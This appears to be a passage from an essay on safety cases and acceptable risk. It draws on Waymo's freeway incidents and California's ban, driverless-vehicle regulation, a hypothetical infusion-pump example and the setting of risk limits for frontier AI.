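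This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average human driver on ordinary streets in the five cities covered. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes them.

### The freeway suspension

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo restricted its freeway service and in June recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo later resumed freeway rides.

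On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the agency saw a recurring problem that earlier fixes had not solved. Waymo then stopped all driverless freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

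Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it calls the episodes largely isolated. Even if both statements are true, they don't show whether its cars can handle closed lanes. An average can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in a thousand runs through a construction zone, and a car has injury crashes there at twenty times the human rate. If it has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers everywhere else, it will still have 80% fewer overall. Passengers would hardly notice the difference, but road workers would be in much more danger than before.

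Waymo's published figures vary even among more common kinds of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. A safety case that claims the cars can handle construction zones needs evidence about construction zones. Waymo describes its crash data as a check made after the fact and says it uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

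McGeorge and Glomsrud adopt Koopman and Widen's proposal to treat safety as a set of constraints rather than one total to minimise. A driverless taxi must protect its passengers and nearby road users and keep out of the way of the emergency services. It can't make up for blocking an ambulance by avoiding crashes elsewhere. Under this approach, the traffic break on Interstate 280 would have counted as a failure even if nobody could have been hurt. Each constraint still needs a threshold, because no driver, human or automated, obeys every closure every time, and demanding perfection could keep safer cars off the road.

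### What the rules require of driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the rules are built around a safety case and a safety management system. Manufacturers must show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that they must also have audited safety processes for the system's whole life, test the system credibly, monitor and report its performance in service, and fit equipment that stores driving data.

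The proposed rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), call for simulation, track tests and tests on real roads, and require a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft prescribed no "bright-line" performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that the drafts relied less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, safety management and monitoring. Without a fixed score, the rules can cover very different vehicles, but two national authorities could read the same case and disagree about which risks are unreasonable. Countries still have to write the global regulation into their own laws.

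California's current rules are more specific. The California DMV announced them on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to carry the public. Automotive Fleet reports that the rules require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for a light vehicle, along with a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

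Completing the 100,000 test miles shows very little by itself. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about a 69% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The test can rule out a terrible system, but it can barely distinguish an excellent one from an average human, so most of the justification has to come from the safety case. Draft wording in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* asked manufacturers for evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk and for an explanation of why the evidence supports that claim. It also allowed the department to consult outside experts.

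Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to setting a threshold. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average human driver used in Waymo's comparison, because that average is taken over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

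### Accepting a case provisionally

An approver who is unsure can allow a small release instead of rejecting the product or accepting it for good. The approver can also require the builder to check the assumptions the case depends on, and agree in advance which findings will reopen the case.

Suppose the infusion pump gives an overdose after 1 restart in 300 because of a fault nobody has noticed. The pump would still have a 37% chance of passing all 300 power-cut trials. If the hospital put fifty of these pumps into use at once, each restarting once a week, it could expect almost nine overdoses in the first year. If it used ten pumps for three months, it could expect fewer than one.

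The smaller release limits the harm, but it is not very good at revealing the fault, because there is a 65% chance that no overdose will occur in those three months. The hospital can learn more by monitoring the assumptions directly. If each pump records its count of the drug before and after every restart, ten pumps will check that assumption about 130 times in three months. A lost count will show up even when the controller is working properly and the patient comes to no harm. The conditions might look like this:

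| Assumption | Check during use | Finding that reopens the case |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses enter the dose in millilitres | A pharmacist compares some entries with prescriptions each week | An entry in the wrong units |
| The count survives a restart | The pump records the count before and after | A restart that lowers the count |
| Power losses on the ward resemble those in the tests | The pump records the voltage and the length of each loss | A loss of more than two hours, or a battery that runs down slowly |

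The hospital and the manufacturer should agree on these findings before the first pump arrives. Once the pumps are in use, the manufacturer has sales to protect and the hospital has staff who depend on them, so both will be tempted to explain away an awkward result.

A change to the product should reopen the case too. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says that driverless-car makers in California need a modified permit for seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, and must do more safety-case work and testing to get it. HSE would demand stronger controls if new knowledge about a hazard showed that the risk was much greater than people had thought, and would accept weaker ones if the risk proved much smaller.

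Reopening a case doesn't have to mean withdrawing the product. California's order covered only freeways, where the evidence had proved inadequate, and Waymo continued to carry passengers on city streets. The earlier pause was less successful, because the cars drove into a closure again after the recall and the return to freeways. According to Potter, the DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways. Waymo and the DMV will still have to agree on what counts as reliable.

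Provisional acceptance is a poor choice when the first failure could be catastrophic or when nobody could reverse the release, as with an AI model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Who sets the limit for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, because Britain hasn't defined an acceptable level and California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety frameworks.

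In conventional risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it measures the risk, because otherwise it could adjust the limit to fit the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence and explains why it is hard to follow for frontier AI. Most AI standards predate general-purpose models, scientists have not reached a stable consensus, and some of the new safety practices may undermine established risk management.

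Developers have defined some capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, to decide when a model needs stronger protection, but not how much risk may remain once the protection is in place. Nobody has set a generally accepted limit on the yearly probability of a catastrophe, or decided how confident a developer must be that the probability is below that limit. It is also unclear whether such a limit should apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies each released four models a year, and each model had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 4% a year.

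Existing risk limits don't transfer easily to frontier AI. HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year works for people who live near a factory, but applied to a risk that everyone in the world shares, it would permit about 800,000 deaths a year on average. ALARP is also hard to apply because it usually relies on established good practice, and frontier developers have little to follow.

A developer may understand its models better than any official does. That is a good reason to ask it how large the risk is, but it doesn't entitle the developer to set the limit, because doing so means accepting risk on other people's behalf. The developer is also in a similar position to the builder who bears a tenth of the loss. It can lose no more than it owns, while the public could lose far more in a catastrophe, so it may stop testing too early even if it estimates the risk honestly.

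Any acceptance of a frontier model should also have an expiry date, because arguments that a model is incapable of causing harm stop holding as capabilities improve. Someone needs the power to act when the date passes or an assumption fails. California's DMV took Waymo's cars off the state's freeways six days after three of them drove into a closure. If a frontier developer's safety case failed similarly, SB 53 would let the state seek a fine but not stop the release.
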